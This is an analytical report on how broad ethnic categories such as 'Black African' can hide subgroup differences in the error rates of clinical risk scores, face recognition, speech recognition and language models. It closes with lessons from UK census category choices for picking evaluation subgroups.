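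Errors are easier to recognise as faults when they arise because the inputs relate to the outcome differently in different groups. QRISK2, a British formula for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, includes ethnicity among its inputs. *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* used patient records that lacked ethnicity, so it applied the formula's setting for White patients to everyone. The paper acknowledges that this would underestimate the risk for people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background and overestimate it for Black Caribbean people and Black African men. Two men with identical blood pressure and cholesterol could get the same score despite having different risks. Adding "Black African" as an input corrects the average for that category, but it applies the same adjustment to Nigerians, Somalis and everyone else in it.

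### Emergency patients in Boston

Movva and colleagues most directly tested whether broad groups hide such errors in practice. They used data on 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients could choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a more specific one such as "Asian - Chinese". This gave 26 subgroups within four broad groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White. People who chose only the broad category formed a subgroup of their own.

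The researchers tested predictions of three outcomes: admission to hospital, which followed about 45% of visits; a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6%); and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of discharge (3%). Two of the five risk scores, NEWS and CART, are existing clinical formulas that use age and vital signs. The other three are logistic regressions, one for each outcome, which the researchers trained on 64 pieces of information about each visit, including age, medical history and a nurse's rating of urgency, but not race.

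They measured the false positive rate, the false negative rate, AUC, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a score finds positive cases without raising many false alarms. They trained the regressions on 30% of the data and tested them on the other 70%, to give small subgroups as many test cases as possible, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. They corrected their significance tests for 312 comparisons.

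The regressions covered 48 combinations of three outcomes, four metrics and four broad groups. In 34 of them, at least one subgroup differed significantly from its broad group. This happened in all 12 combinations for the false positive rate and in six of 12 for AUC. Within the Black group, at least one subgroup differed significantly in nine of 12 combinations.

For each outcome and metric, the researchers also calculated the standard deviation across the four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients) and the standard deviation across the subgroups inside each broad group, averaged over the four. The variation within broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and metric, and more than twice as large in some, so an evaluator who compared only the broad groups would usually have missed more variation than they found.

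The result doesn't seem to depend on one type of model. For admissions and critical outcomes, NEWS did well and badly on largely the same subgroups as the regressions, even though it wasn't trained on the Boston data. The subgroups also ranked similarly under a more complex model built from decision trees, but fewer of the differences between them were significant. There were no significant differences among Hispanic subgroups for critical outcomes or among Asian subgroups for return visits.

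### What caused the differences in Boston

Movva and colleagues found little evidence that the models did worse on small subgroups, even though these supply fewer training examples. Subgroup size did not correlate significantly with any of the four metrics for admissions or critical outcomes, but it did with two of them for return visits. The size of a subgroup therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether its error rates will be unusual.

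Base rates explained more. Across the 26 subgroups, they correlated with both error rates and with the area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.56 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital counted as White, are a real example of subgroup E. Doctors admitted them less often than White patients overall, and the model missed more of those who were admitted and wrongly flagged fewer of those who weren't. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, since even random guessing gets a better precision-recall figure when the outcome is more common. AUC also varied significantly between subgroups but didn't correlate with base rates, so base rates can't be the whole explanation.

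The subgroups also differed in their illnesses, and therefore in some of the models' inputs. Compared with other patients in the same broad group, Indian patients were about three times as likely to have an underactive thyroid, and Russian patients were 2.7 times as likely to have congestive heart failure. Black patients who chose only the broad label had more recorded illnesses than those who described themselves as African, Caribbean or Cape Verdean. Movva and colleagues suggest that more of the patients who chose these specific labels were immigrants, who tend to be healthier, as researchers have also found in Britain.

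The researchers tested whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes differed between subgroups by fitting two regressions within each broad group. The first let overall risk differ between subgroups, and the second also let each input's relationship to the outcome differ. For admissions and critical outcomes, the second regression fitted significantly better in all four broad groups. For return visits, the test found no such difference between Asian subgroups. In three of the four broad groups, the link between the nurse's urgency rating and critical outcomes varied between subgroups, so the same rating could indicate a different level of danger for different patients.

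The calibration results support this. If subgroups differed only in how many people had each level of risk, as D and E do, a calibrated score would stay calibrated in all of them. The Boston scores were well calibrated for patients overall, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points for admissions and under 0.3 for the other outcomes. But in 8 of the 12 combinations of broad group and outcome, at least one subgroup had a significantly different calibration error. Chance alone tends to raise calibration error in small subgroups, so these results are weaker evidence than the regressions.

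All three routes were therefore present in Boston, though the tests don't show how much each contributed to the error gaps. To narrow a particular gap, a hospital would still have to find out whether it needed better inputs, a different formula or neither. Movva and colleagues point out that adding each subgroup's average risk to the formula would not be enough, because that leaves the ranking of patients within the subgroup unchanged.

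### How far the Boston result carries

Boston tells us least about the kind of category that Aspinall criticised. These are the subgroups of Black patients in the data:

| Subgroup | Patients | Visits | Share of Black patients' visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose only "Black" | 25,496 | 76,118 | 83% |
| Cape Verdean | 2,677 | 7,588 | 8% |
| African | 2,349 | 4,837 | 5% |
| Caribbean | 1,574 | 3,625 | 4% |

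The people in the top row may have had many origins, and no one can now separate them. Some may not have identified with a narrower group, and others may not have found theirs on the form. "African" is a single subgroup, so any differences between Nigerian, Somali and Ethiopian patients remain hidden. It was also the only one of the four in which no diagnosis was significantly more common than among other Black patients. African patients may have had no distinctive pattern of illness, or the 2,349 patients may have been too few, or too varied in origin, for one to appear.

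The finding that variation was greater within broad groups than between them also needs some caution, because small samples produce erratic rates, which inflate the apparent variation between subgroups even when the true rates are equal. Movva and colleagues checked for this by shrinking the broad groups to about 15% of their size, so that they averaged as many patients as the subgroups. Variation was still greater within broad groups than between them for the same outcomes and metrics.

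But that average, about 7,000 patients, is misleading because only two of the 26 subgroups are that large. More than half of the subgroups have fewer than 1,000 patients, while even the smallest of the shrunken broad groups has about 1,700. The check therefore removes only part of the inflation. The significance tests avoid this problem because they account for each subgroup's uncertainty. It is safer to conclude that broad groups hid real differences than that the hidden differences were larger than the visible ones.

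The recorded outcomes are also a problem, because hospital admission is partly a doctor's decision. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) used records from the same database to estimate how high a patient's risk of death had to be before doctors admitted them. The threshold was about 0.8% for Asian patients and 0.3% for Black and White patients. If doctors sent home an Asian patient at a level of risk for which they would have admitted a White patient, a correct high-risk score would count as a false positive. Some of the error gaps in Boston may therefore reflect doctors' decisions. Deaths are less affected, but the critical outcome also includes transfers to intensive care, which depend on a decision too.

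Finally, all the patients came from one emergency department. Movva and colleagues warn against applying their findings about specific subgroups elsewhere, and later research supports this warning.

### Later tests in other health systems

Two studies of an American heart-risk formula are partial replications. The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023, estimate ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease without using race. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested them on 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California. They measured calibration with a slope, where 1 is ideal and a lower figure means the equations overestimated risk.

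The slope ranged from 0.73 for Chinese patients to 0.99 for Indian patients among Asian subgroups, but only from 0.95 to 1.04 among Hispanic subgroups. It varied more between the broad groups, from 0.84 for Asian patients to 1.18 for White patients, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in Boston. Yan and colleagues considered the differences between subgroups modest and concluded that the equations worked well across these populations.

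The similar figures for Hispanic patients are weaker evidence than they look, because half of these patients were in a combined "other Hispanic" subgroup and only 44 of the Puerto Rican patients developed cardiovascular disease. Yan and colleagues also found that the relationship between risk factors and disease differed between subgroups. Filipino and Mexican patients had similar ages, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes rates, yet the equations overestimated risk for the Filipino patients and were accurate for the Mexican ones. Something the equations leave out must account for the difference.

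Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, repeated the test among 110,855 Asian adults in a Southern California health system. For Asian patients as a whole, the basic equations predicted 1.18 times as much disease as occurred. The ratio was 1.39 for Korean patients and 1.06 for Filipino patients, a difference that chance would not easily explain. About a quarter of the Asian adults had not given a more specific group. Official statistics have often combined Asians with Pacific Islanders, for whom the equations predicted only 0.86 times as much disease as occurred.

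A version of the equations with more inputs, including blood sugar and neighbourhood deprivation, reduced the overestimate for several Asian subgroups. Predictions for Asian patients as a whole came close to the observed rate, with a ratio of 0.96. But predictions for White patients became less accurate, and their ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

The two Californian studies also found different errors for individual subgroups. Yan and colleagues found that the equations overestimated risk by at least 23% in every Asian subgroup, including Filipinos, for whom Au and colleagues found an overestimate of only 6%. The studies defined cardiovascular disease differently. Yan and colleagues counted diagnoses from outpatient visits, while Au and colleagues relied mainly on hospital records and deaths. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a published error for Filipino patients holds in another hospital,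 even for the same equations.

In Singapore, *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* tested an older American formula on populations that a US hospital might all record as "Asian". The formula overestimated risk among Chinese and Malay people, and its estimates for Indians were poorly calibrated in a different way. Recalibrating it with local data helped, although some errors remained for Chinese people and Malay women in one of the two cohorts.

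The largest gaps may also be between groups that no ethnic label identifies. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for subgroups in which a system for detecting an enlarged heart performed unusually. The subgroups it found had larger gaps than those defined by recorded patient or image information, and in 11 of the 15, accuracy differed significantly from that of the remaining cases. In one subgroup, the system caught 98% of the true cases but also wrongly flagged 98% of the people without the condition. Differences in base rates weren't enough to explain the gaps.

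There is much less evidence for subgroups of Black patients. Yan and colleagues kept all 12,134 Black patients in one group, and Au and colleagues did not include Black patients. In Britain, *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep-learning model developed with data from 469,496 patients. The model ranked Black and South Asian patients' risks less accurately, but the study recorded ethnicity in nine categories, too few to distinguish many of the populations within "Black African".

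Researchers sometimes have finer labels and don't use them. *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026) tested a model that uses heart tracings to find patients whose hearts pump weakly. The records distinguished African, African American, Cape Verdean and Caribbean patients, but the researchers merged all four into "Black". They then reported that the model performed comparably to or better than an existing one in almost all subgroups.

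## Evidence from face recognition, speech recognition and language models

Faces, voices and written messages reflect a person's family origins more directly than the measurements used in clinical risk scores, such as blood pressure, which need not differ between people of Nigerian and Somali origin. Face recognition systems respond to facial anatomy, speech recognisers to accent, and language models to details in a message, such as a name, nationality or dialect. Error rates could therefore differ more between subgroups of African origin in these systems than in medicine.

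### Face recognition by country of birth

A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. If they actually show different people, the result is a false match, a kind of false positive.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit and summarizes the results in *FRTE Demographics*. *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches, which occur even with excellent photographs, mainly to similar anatomy. They can also be more common in a group with few faces in the training images. An algorithm trained on many West African faces and few East African ones might mistake one Somali woman for another more often than one Nigerian woman for another. Missed matches depend more on photography, such as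 whether a camera underexposes dark skin.

NIST measures false match rates by comparing portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. Such pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce 3 false matches per 100,000 pairs overall, then calculates separate rates for 50 groups (every combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes).

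In its 2019 study of demographic effects in face recognition, NIST treated West and East Africa as separate regions. In one experiment, it made about 195 billion comparisons between photographs of 696,288 people. Across the study, NIST found the highest false positive rates among West African, East African and East Asian people and the lowest among Eastern Europeans. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches often differed by a factor of less than three.

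The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* reports that nearly all comparisons outside Somalia had false match rates below 1%. A rate of 1% is more than 300 times the 0.003% that NIST's thresholds had produced on police mugshots. The association, a trade body, cites the figure to show how low the rates were elsewhere, but the Somali exception matters for a group that combines Somalis with Nigerians. The high rate may reflect errors in the records, because if one person appears under two names, a correct match between the two photographs counts as a false one. An evaluator would have to check the records before concluding that the algorithms confuse Somali faces.

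NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) charts false match rates by country of birth for each named algorithm, but developers have had seven years to replace those algorithms. NIST's current summaries don't compare East Africans with West Africans. The one-to-one summary, last updated in March 2025, gives the ratio of each algorithm's false match rate for East Africans to its rate for Eastern Europeans, but gives no such ratio for West Africans. The test of one-to-many search, in which an algorithm looks for one face in a large database, includes West Africans but no East Africans. Combining results from the two tests wouldn't give a fair comparison, because one-to-many error rates also depend on who is in the database.

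In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, one algorithm's searches for West African women produced false positives about 19 times as often as its searches for Eastern European women, and its searches for East Asian women did so about 200 times as often. But the database contained about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If nearly all the false matches were between women from the same region, dividing by group size gives a rough risk per comparison, which is about 50 times the Eastern European level for West African women and 60 times for East Asian women. Most of the apparent difference between these two groups would then come from the group sizes in the database.

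NIST uses country of birth because it has no detailed data on ethnicity. It keeps South and East Asia apart because a single Asian group would combine people who look too different, but it combines Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal and several other countries into "West Africa" to get a larger sample. It acknowledges that even Nigeria includes Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and other groups that it can't distinguish. It also selects countries with little recent migration between continents, and gives the UK as an example of a country that doesn't meet this criterion. Anyone assessing accuracy for people born in London to Ghanaian parents therefore has to rely on results for people born in Ghana.

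### Police face recognition in Britain

British tests have the opposite limitation, because they use people recruited in Britain but don't separate Africans from other Black people. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested three algorithms for the police since 2025. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec's algorithm, which searches the Police National Database. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers an algorithm for a new Home Office matching service, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers one that scans crowds in the street.

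All three tests used images of the same 401 people, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Of these, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black, 168 as White, and 24 as mixed or other. The laboratory compared these images with about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and White men and women.

The table shows how often each algorithm returned a false match for someone who wasn't in the database. The rates are for lenient thresholds, at which the algorithms make enough errors to compare groups. The laboratory chose the thresholds separately for each algorithm, so the table can't be used to rank them.

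| | Cognitec (threshold 0.8) | Idemia (threshold 2010) | Corsight (threshold 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

Black women had the highest rate with every algorithm, although the differences for Idemia were not statistically significant. With Cognitec, the rate was 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people. The 5.5% combines a higher rate for Black women with a much lower one for Black men. An evaluator who divided the results only by ethnic group would wrongly conclude that Black men had a high rate, when theirs was less than a tenth of the rate for Asian men.

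When police search for an unknown suspect, a false match mainly harms the person in the database, who may come under suspicion. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the suspects' ethnicity and sex followed arrest statistics. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests, but they would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at an even more lenient Cognitec threshold. This estimate uses the test's evenly balanced database, so the real share could differ.

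At a stricter threshold of 0.9, Cognitec made no false matches, but it missed 13% of true matches for Black people, 9% for White people and 2% for Asian people. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, which left almost no room for groups to differ. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that this version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has since updated it several times. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

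Idemia's algorithm made no errors for any participant at thresholds from 3052 to 3981, so grouping the 111 Black participants together hid no differences between subgroups. But if few or none of them were Somali, this result doesn't show that the algorithm would be as accurate for Somalis. At a much stricter threshold, the algorithm missed 10% of true matches for Black women and 5% for Black men, a statistically significant difference.

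For Corsight, the laboratory found no significant differences by ethnicity or sex at threshold 55. But there were only seven false alerts at that setting, from three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven, on about half of her walks past the cameras. An algorithm can repeatedly misidentify the same face, so filming the same 60 Black women more often would reveal little about other Black women. At threshold 50 and below, the differences in false alerts became significant, and Black women had the highest rate.

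Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) compares this test with a University of Cambridge study of the force's system. Both found that the system was best at identifying Black men on the watchlist of people the police are looking for, but the difference was significant only in the Cambridge study. In the laboratory's test at threshold 55, the system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reported that Essex paused its cameras after the Cambridge study. The force later concluded that threshold 55 was equitable. This dispute was about correct matches. If the gap is real, a wanted White man is more likely than a wanted Black man to walk past undetected, even if the system rarely stops innocent people of either group.

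The laboratory combined the police ethnicity codes for African, Caribbean and other Black backgrounds, so its results can't show whether errors differ between Black people of different origins. If a third of the 60 Black women were African, Cognitec's false positive rate for them could have been anywhere from zero to about 30% and still be consistent with the 9.9% for all Black women. A separate result for "African" would narrow this range, but it would still combine Nigerians and Somalis, as the census category does.

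### Speech recognition by accent

Word error rate, the usual measure of a speech recogniser, is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. A speaker's accent depends partly on their first language and where they learned English, so a recogniser trained on little Nigerian English may have a higher error rate on it than on Kenyan English.

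AfriSpeech-200 is a collection of 200 hours of English, read aloud by 2,463 speakers with 120 African accents. Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, combined it with other recordings, including parliamentary debates and medical conversations, and tested about 20 systems. These are the word error rates of six of them by country:

| System | Nigeria | Ghana | Kenya | Rwanda | Uganda | South Africa |
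|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Whisper-large-v3 | 27% | 27% | 17% | 21% | 16% | 20% |
| Microsoft Azure | 26% | 23% | 18% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| AWS Transcribe | 28% | 23% | 18% | 31% | 24% | 25% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 25% | 21% | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 40% | 60% | 58% | 16% | 15% | 60% |
| Intron-Sahara | 16% | 16% | 12% | 18% | 12% | 18% |

Five of the six systems made more errors with Nigerian speakers than with Kenyan ones, and for Whisper, Azure and AWS the error rate was at least 1.5 times as high. Ashungafac and colleagues write that error rates doubled or tripled between East African accents and West or North African ones, but the gap is smaller in their averages across all the systems, which were 31% for Nigeria, 28% for Ghana, 24% for Kenya and 21% for Uganda.

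The types of recording also differed between countries, which probably explains much of the apparent difference between accents. GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate was about 60% for Ghana, Kenya and South Africa but only about 15% for Rwanda and Uganda. The parliamentary debates came from Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, and its error rate on those debates was 64%. For a fair comparison, speakers from each country would have to read the same text in similar conditions.

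Another weakness is the small number of speakers per accent. Ashungafac and colleagues report speakers and hours by subject area instead of by accent. Their medical recordings cover 95 accents with 519 speakers and 30 hours of speech, an average of five or six speakers and 19 minutes per accent. A few people who speak unusually fast or have poor microphones could change the result for an accent.

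The benchmark's creators work for Intron Health, which develops Sahara, the system that did best. Sahara's advantage is plausible, because the company trained it on African English, but independent testers should confirm it. The published country results for its successor, Sahara V2, look like a copying error. Five of the seven figures match, in the same order, its results on five datasets that aren't divided by country.

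Names cause more speech recognition errors than accents do. Sahara V2 had an error rate of 12% on recordings full of African names, while every system from another company had an error rate between 60% and 85%. A hospital phone line could transcribe most of a conversation correctly and still fail to find the patient's record because it got the name wrong. These results aren't divided by country, so they don't show whether Somali names are harder to recognise than Ghanaian ones.

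### Speech recognition by language

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), also from Intron Health, tested recognition of unscripted speech in African languages. These include the languages of Nigeria's three largest ethnic groups, so the results show how much error rates can differ within one nationality. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that has since been superseded, had an error rate of 27% for Hausa, 30% for Yoruba and 43% for Igbo. Sahara-v2's rates were almost equal, at 28%, 27% and 29%. A difference between subgroups in one system may therefore not exist in another, so an evaluator has to test the system that people will use.

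Word error rates, however, are hard to compare across languages. In Yoruba, tone distinguishes words, so a word that is correct except for its tone counts as a full error. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) found a word error rate of 79% for Yoruba, but a rate of 15% when they counted errors in the phonetic features that make up each sound. A high word error rate for a tonal language may therefore exaggerate how badly the system recognised the speech.

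The benchmarks omit some of the largest African communities in Britain. Of the five African birthplaces that Mitton and Aspinall studied, Nigeria and Ghana have results for accented English by country, but Somalia, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo do not. *AfriVox-v2* includes Shona, which is spoken in Zimbabwe, but not Somali or Lingala. Its samples for Fulani (46 sentences) and Ga (16) are too small to support a firm conclusion about either language.

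American results are another possible substitute. Ashungafac and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which commercial speech recognisers made twice as many errors with African American Vernacular English as with standard American English. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that African American English, Jamaican Patwa and Caribbean creoles are still underrepresented in training and evaluation data. But a teenager raised in London by Somali parents may speak none of these varieties and may not have a Somali accent, so neither African nor American results can establish the error rate for that teenager.

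### Language models

A language model can treat people of different origins unequally by giving some of them worse answers, or by making assumptions about some that it wouldn't make about others. When the questions have correct answers, evaluators can measure answer quality as an error rate. Stereotyping needs a separate measure, because an accurate reply can still contain an insulting assumption.

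*NaijaS2ST* (2026) compares how well systems translate the same English material into Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Naijá (Nigerian Pidgin) when it is spoken with a British or a Nigerian accent. The best systems that first transcribe the speech and then translate the text generally did better with the British accent. The best language model that processes the audio directly did about equally well with both accents when translating into Hausa, Igbo and Naijá, but noticeably worse with the British accent when translating into Yoruba.

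This result fits the speech benchmarks, where the size of a gap also depended on the system. But people who grew up in Britain in Nigerian families may combine features of British and Nigerian accents, so comparing the two accents doesn't show how well the same model would work for them.

For written questions, Ashungafac and colleagues cite IrokoBench, a 2025 test in 17 African languages in which language models did far worse than people at reasoning and answering questions. A model's weakness in Hausa or Shona is little evidence of how it treats someone of Nigerian or Zimbabwean origin who writes to it in English. To test for unequal treatment, an evaluator would send the same English question many times, changing only the name, nationality or dialect. Neither *NaijaS2ST* nor IrokoBench does this, so neither can show whether a model gives Somali users worse advice than Ghanaian users or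 stereotypes them more.

Such a test would need to score quality and stereotyping separately, because one can improve while the other gets worse. For example, a model that gives housing advice might assume that anyone with a Somali name lives in social housing. In England and Wales, 72% of Somalis do, so the assumption could raise the share of correct answers while giving the other 28% advice for the wrong kind of home.

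A single list of "African" names could also hide such an assumption if only a few of the names on it were Somali.

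## Choosing the finer groups

An evaluator who wants to examine differences within a group such as "Black African" has to decide how to divide it. Britain's census offices face the same decision every ten years and have published their reasons in detail.

### How census offices choose

Aspinall suggests that people may be able to handle at most about twenty ethnic categories on a form they fill in themselves. For the 1991 and 2001 censuses, officials had no explicit rules for choosing the categories, not even a minimum group size. Irish organisations won a box in 2001 with a campaign based mainly on disadvantage, since people born in Ireland had the highest death rate in England and Wales after allowing for age. But disadvantage alone did not guarantee a box, and Gypsies and Irish Travellers did not get one until 2011.

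For the 2011 census, ONS introduced a scoring tool to choose among 22 candidates for two new boxes. The UK Statistics Authority's *Final recommended questions for the 2011 Census in England and Wales* (2009) explains that ONS scored each candidate on four principles: how much users needed information on the group, whether another source could supply it, whether the box would be clear and acceptable and give good data, and whether the results would remain comparable with 2001. ONS chose "Arab" and "Gypsy or Irish Traveller".

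ONS did not score the boxes already on the form. It kept them all because users wanted to compare the new figures with those from 2001. Nobody had to show that a single "African" box was more useful than the two or three that might have replaced it.

For the 2021 census, ONS received requests for 55 new boxes. It dropped 47 because it found little evidence that policy makers or local services needed the information, and gave the others a weighted score:

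| Requested box | Score | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | 16.5 | New box | Only 730 people wrote in "Roma" in 2011, against an estimated population of 194,000 |
| Somali | 13.5 | Write-in space under "African" | Users needed the data, but some participants objected to a box for Somalis alone |
| Sikh | 12 | No box | The religion question already identified nearly all Sikhs |
| Jewish | 9.5 | No box | Jewish focus groups found it unacceptable |
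| Kashmiri | 9.5 | No box | In earlier research, some people were unsure which box to tick |
| Korean | 8.5 | No box | 97% of people who wrote in "Korean" did so in the same place, so ONS could count them |
| Gypsy and Irish Traveller, separately | 8 | Shared box kept | Services had little need for separate figures |

Much of this applies to AI evaluation. If a dataset already records religion or country of birth, an evaluator may not need a new label to identify the group. An evaluator who changes the groups between two tests can't tell whether the system improved, but finer groups that add up to the old broad ones avoid this problem. ONS pointed out that separate counts of Gypsies and Irish Travellers could be added together to match the old category.

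Population size mattered in practice, although it was not one of the scored principles. Aspinall notes that a national form can't include every group that is large in one area, and that there was no box for Filipinos, although the government estimated that there were 250,000. A hospital that tests a system on its own patients can choose the groups that matter locally.

The Government Statistical Service's *Review of the ethnicity harmonised standard* (2026), meant to inform the 2031 censuses, uses similar criteria. It also accepts the existing categories without scoring them. An evaluator can question those categories and record several facts about each test case, whereas a census respondent ticks one box.

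### Scotland's alternatives

Scotland has tried two other ways to divide its African category. In 2006 its census office tested a new question on about 50,000 households, according to Scotland's Census. The question offered regional African categories and replaced colour terms, using "European" for "White" and "African or Caribbean" for "Black". Aspinall reports that officials compared the answers with the same people's 2001 census records and found that some people recorded as "White" in 2001 had chosen African categories in the test because they misunderstood the new categories.

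White people from southern Africa have a similar difficulty with the word "African". In tests for the English form, one man wrote in "South African" as his White background and then ticked "White and Black African". White southern Africans also complicate grouping people by country. If an evaluator selected faces by birthplace to test a camera on Black southern Africans, the sample would include some White Zimbabweans, who could make the camera look more accurate than it is.

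The other approach was free text. In 2011, people in Scotland could tick "African, African Scottish or African British" or write in an answer. Scotland's Census counted 29,638 people in the African group. It recorded 28,577 of them only as "African", 336 as Nigerian and 238 as Somali, and concluded that the tick-box had limited the detail. Scotland's later question has no African tick-box and asks people to write in their group, according to Ethnicity facts and figures, a UK government website.

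The 2021 form for England and Wales showed that a tick-box and a detailed answer can go together, if the question asks for both.

### Five ways to divide "Black African"

Aspinall considered both a regional split and a free-text answer feasible for England and Wales. He also thought that surveys might now list Nigerians and Somalis separately, both for their numbers and, for Somalis, because their circumstances were so different. Language, religion and migrant generation are other possible dividing lines, and each would have separated different people:

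| Divide by | Separates | Still combines |
|---|---|---|
| Region of origin | Nigerians from Somalis and Zimbabweans | Nigerians with Ghanaians, and Somalis with Ugandans |
| Country of birth | Nigerians from Ghanaians, and Somalis from Ugandans | Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba speakers born in Nigeria, and everyone born in Britain |
| Home language | Hausa speakers from Igbo speakers | People of every origin who speak English at home |
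| Religion | Most Somalis from most Congolese | Somalis with Muslim Nigerians |
| Migrant generation | People who moved to Britain from people born there | British-born people of every origin |

Grouping by region would have shown the employment gap between men born in Ghana and men born in Somalia, but it would have hidden the gap in school results between Somali and Luganda speakers, since both languages come from East Africa. Grouping by religion would have separated Somalis from Congolese, although Mitton and Aspinall found that the two communities needed much the same help.

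A variable can also miss many of the people it is meant to identify. ONS judged main language the best substitute for a Somali tick-box, but it identified only 53% of the people who wrote in "Somali" in 2011. Combining variables also soon produces too many groups to manage. Five regions, two religions and two generations already make 20 groups.

### Matching the groups to the error

A census has to serve many purposes at once. An evaluator knows which system is under test and can ask what might make it fail, which suggests the following procedure:

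1. Name the harm that an error would cause.
2. Work out which of the system's inputs could produce that error.
3. Choose the variable closest to that input.
4. Check the choice with people who would suffer the error.

For example, a hospital phone line might transcribe what callers say, and a transcription error could lead to a lost or wrong appointment. The system's input is the sound of the caller's voice, which accent affects far more directly than nationality does, so the evaluator could record each caller's first language and where they learned English. A woman who grew up in London with Somali parents might then belong in the same group as other Londoners.

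The evaluator should still keep the ethnic label, because the two variables answer different questions. Suppose that a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for people who learned English in Britain and 35% for people who learned it abroad, whatever their origin. If 80% of the Somali callers and 40% of the Nigerian callers learned it abroad, and all of them speak for equally long, the error rates are

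Somali callers: 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%

Nigerian callers: 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%.

The ethnic labels show that Somali callers bear more of the errors. Where callers learned English explains why, and the developer can use that information to decide which recordings to collect. If a gap remained between Somali and Nigerian callers who had all learned English abroad, the evaluator would have to look for another cause, such as their first language.

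Evaluating face recognition can require two grouping variables, because these systems make two kinds of error. If a system misses true matches because the camera underexposes dark skin, the relevant variable is skin tone. Hanna and colleagues point out that *Gender Shades*, a well-known audit of face analysis systems by Buolamwini and Gebru, grouped people by skin tone because racial and ethnic labels were unstable. But skin tone would be a poor guide to false matches, which depend more on facial anatomy. A system may confuse a Somali woman and a Nigerian woman with different sets of people, even if their skin is equally dark. For this kind of error, family origin is a closer substitute for facial appearance than skin tone is.

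Hanna and colleagues also warn against sorting people by facial measurements, because physiognomists once claimed to read character from such measurements. A group defined by skin tone or facial features isn't a race, so an evaluator who calls it one misreports what the test measured.

For clinical scores, useful variables include the base rate of the disease and a patient's history of care. A score that counts past diagnoses may make a recent migrant look healthy because the record is short. Short records might also explain why Black patients in Boston who gave a specific origin had fewer recorded illnesses, though another possible explanation is that migrants are healthier. Grouping patients by how long they have been patients at the hospital would help to distinguish the two explanations.

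Some errors depend on what a system or a person takes someone to be. Hanna and colleagues adapt a table by the sociologist Roth that matches measures of race to the outcomes they suit. The box people tick on a form suits research on disease rates. Racial profiling in public depends on how a person looks to a stranger, and discrimination over jobs and housing can depend on an accent or a surname. A language model given only a name can't respond to the sender's actual origin, so an evaluator should group the test messages by name. The model may treat a Somali woman who has taken her English husband's surname the same as her English neighbours.

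The last step is to ask the people concerned. Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness work should start from the injustices that affected groups describe. Somali callers might say that the phone line recognises their accent well enough but always gets their names wrong, and the evaluator would then need a different test.

Such conversations also show whether people will use a label. In an ONS test of a form with a Sikh box, most people who gave Sikh as their religion still ticked "Indian" for their ethnic group. ONS interviewed 20 people who identified as Somali, African, Caribbean or Black British before it settled on the write-in answer for Africans, and most evaluators could manage that many interviews. The Government Statistical Service also plans to test new boxes on people who should not tick them, which could catch misunderstandings like those in Scotland.

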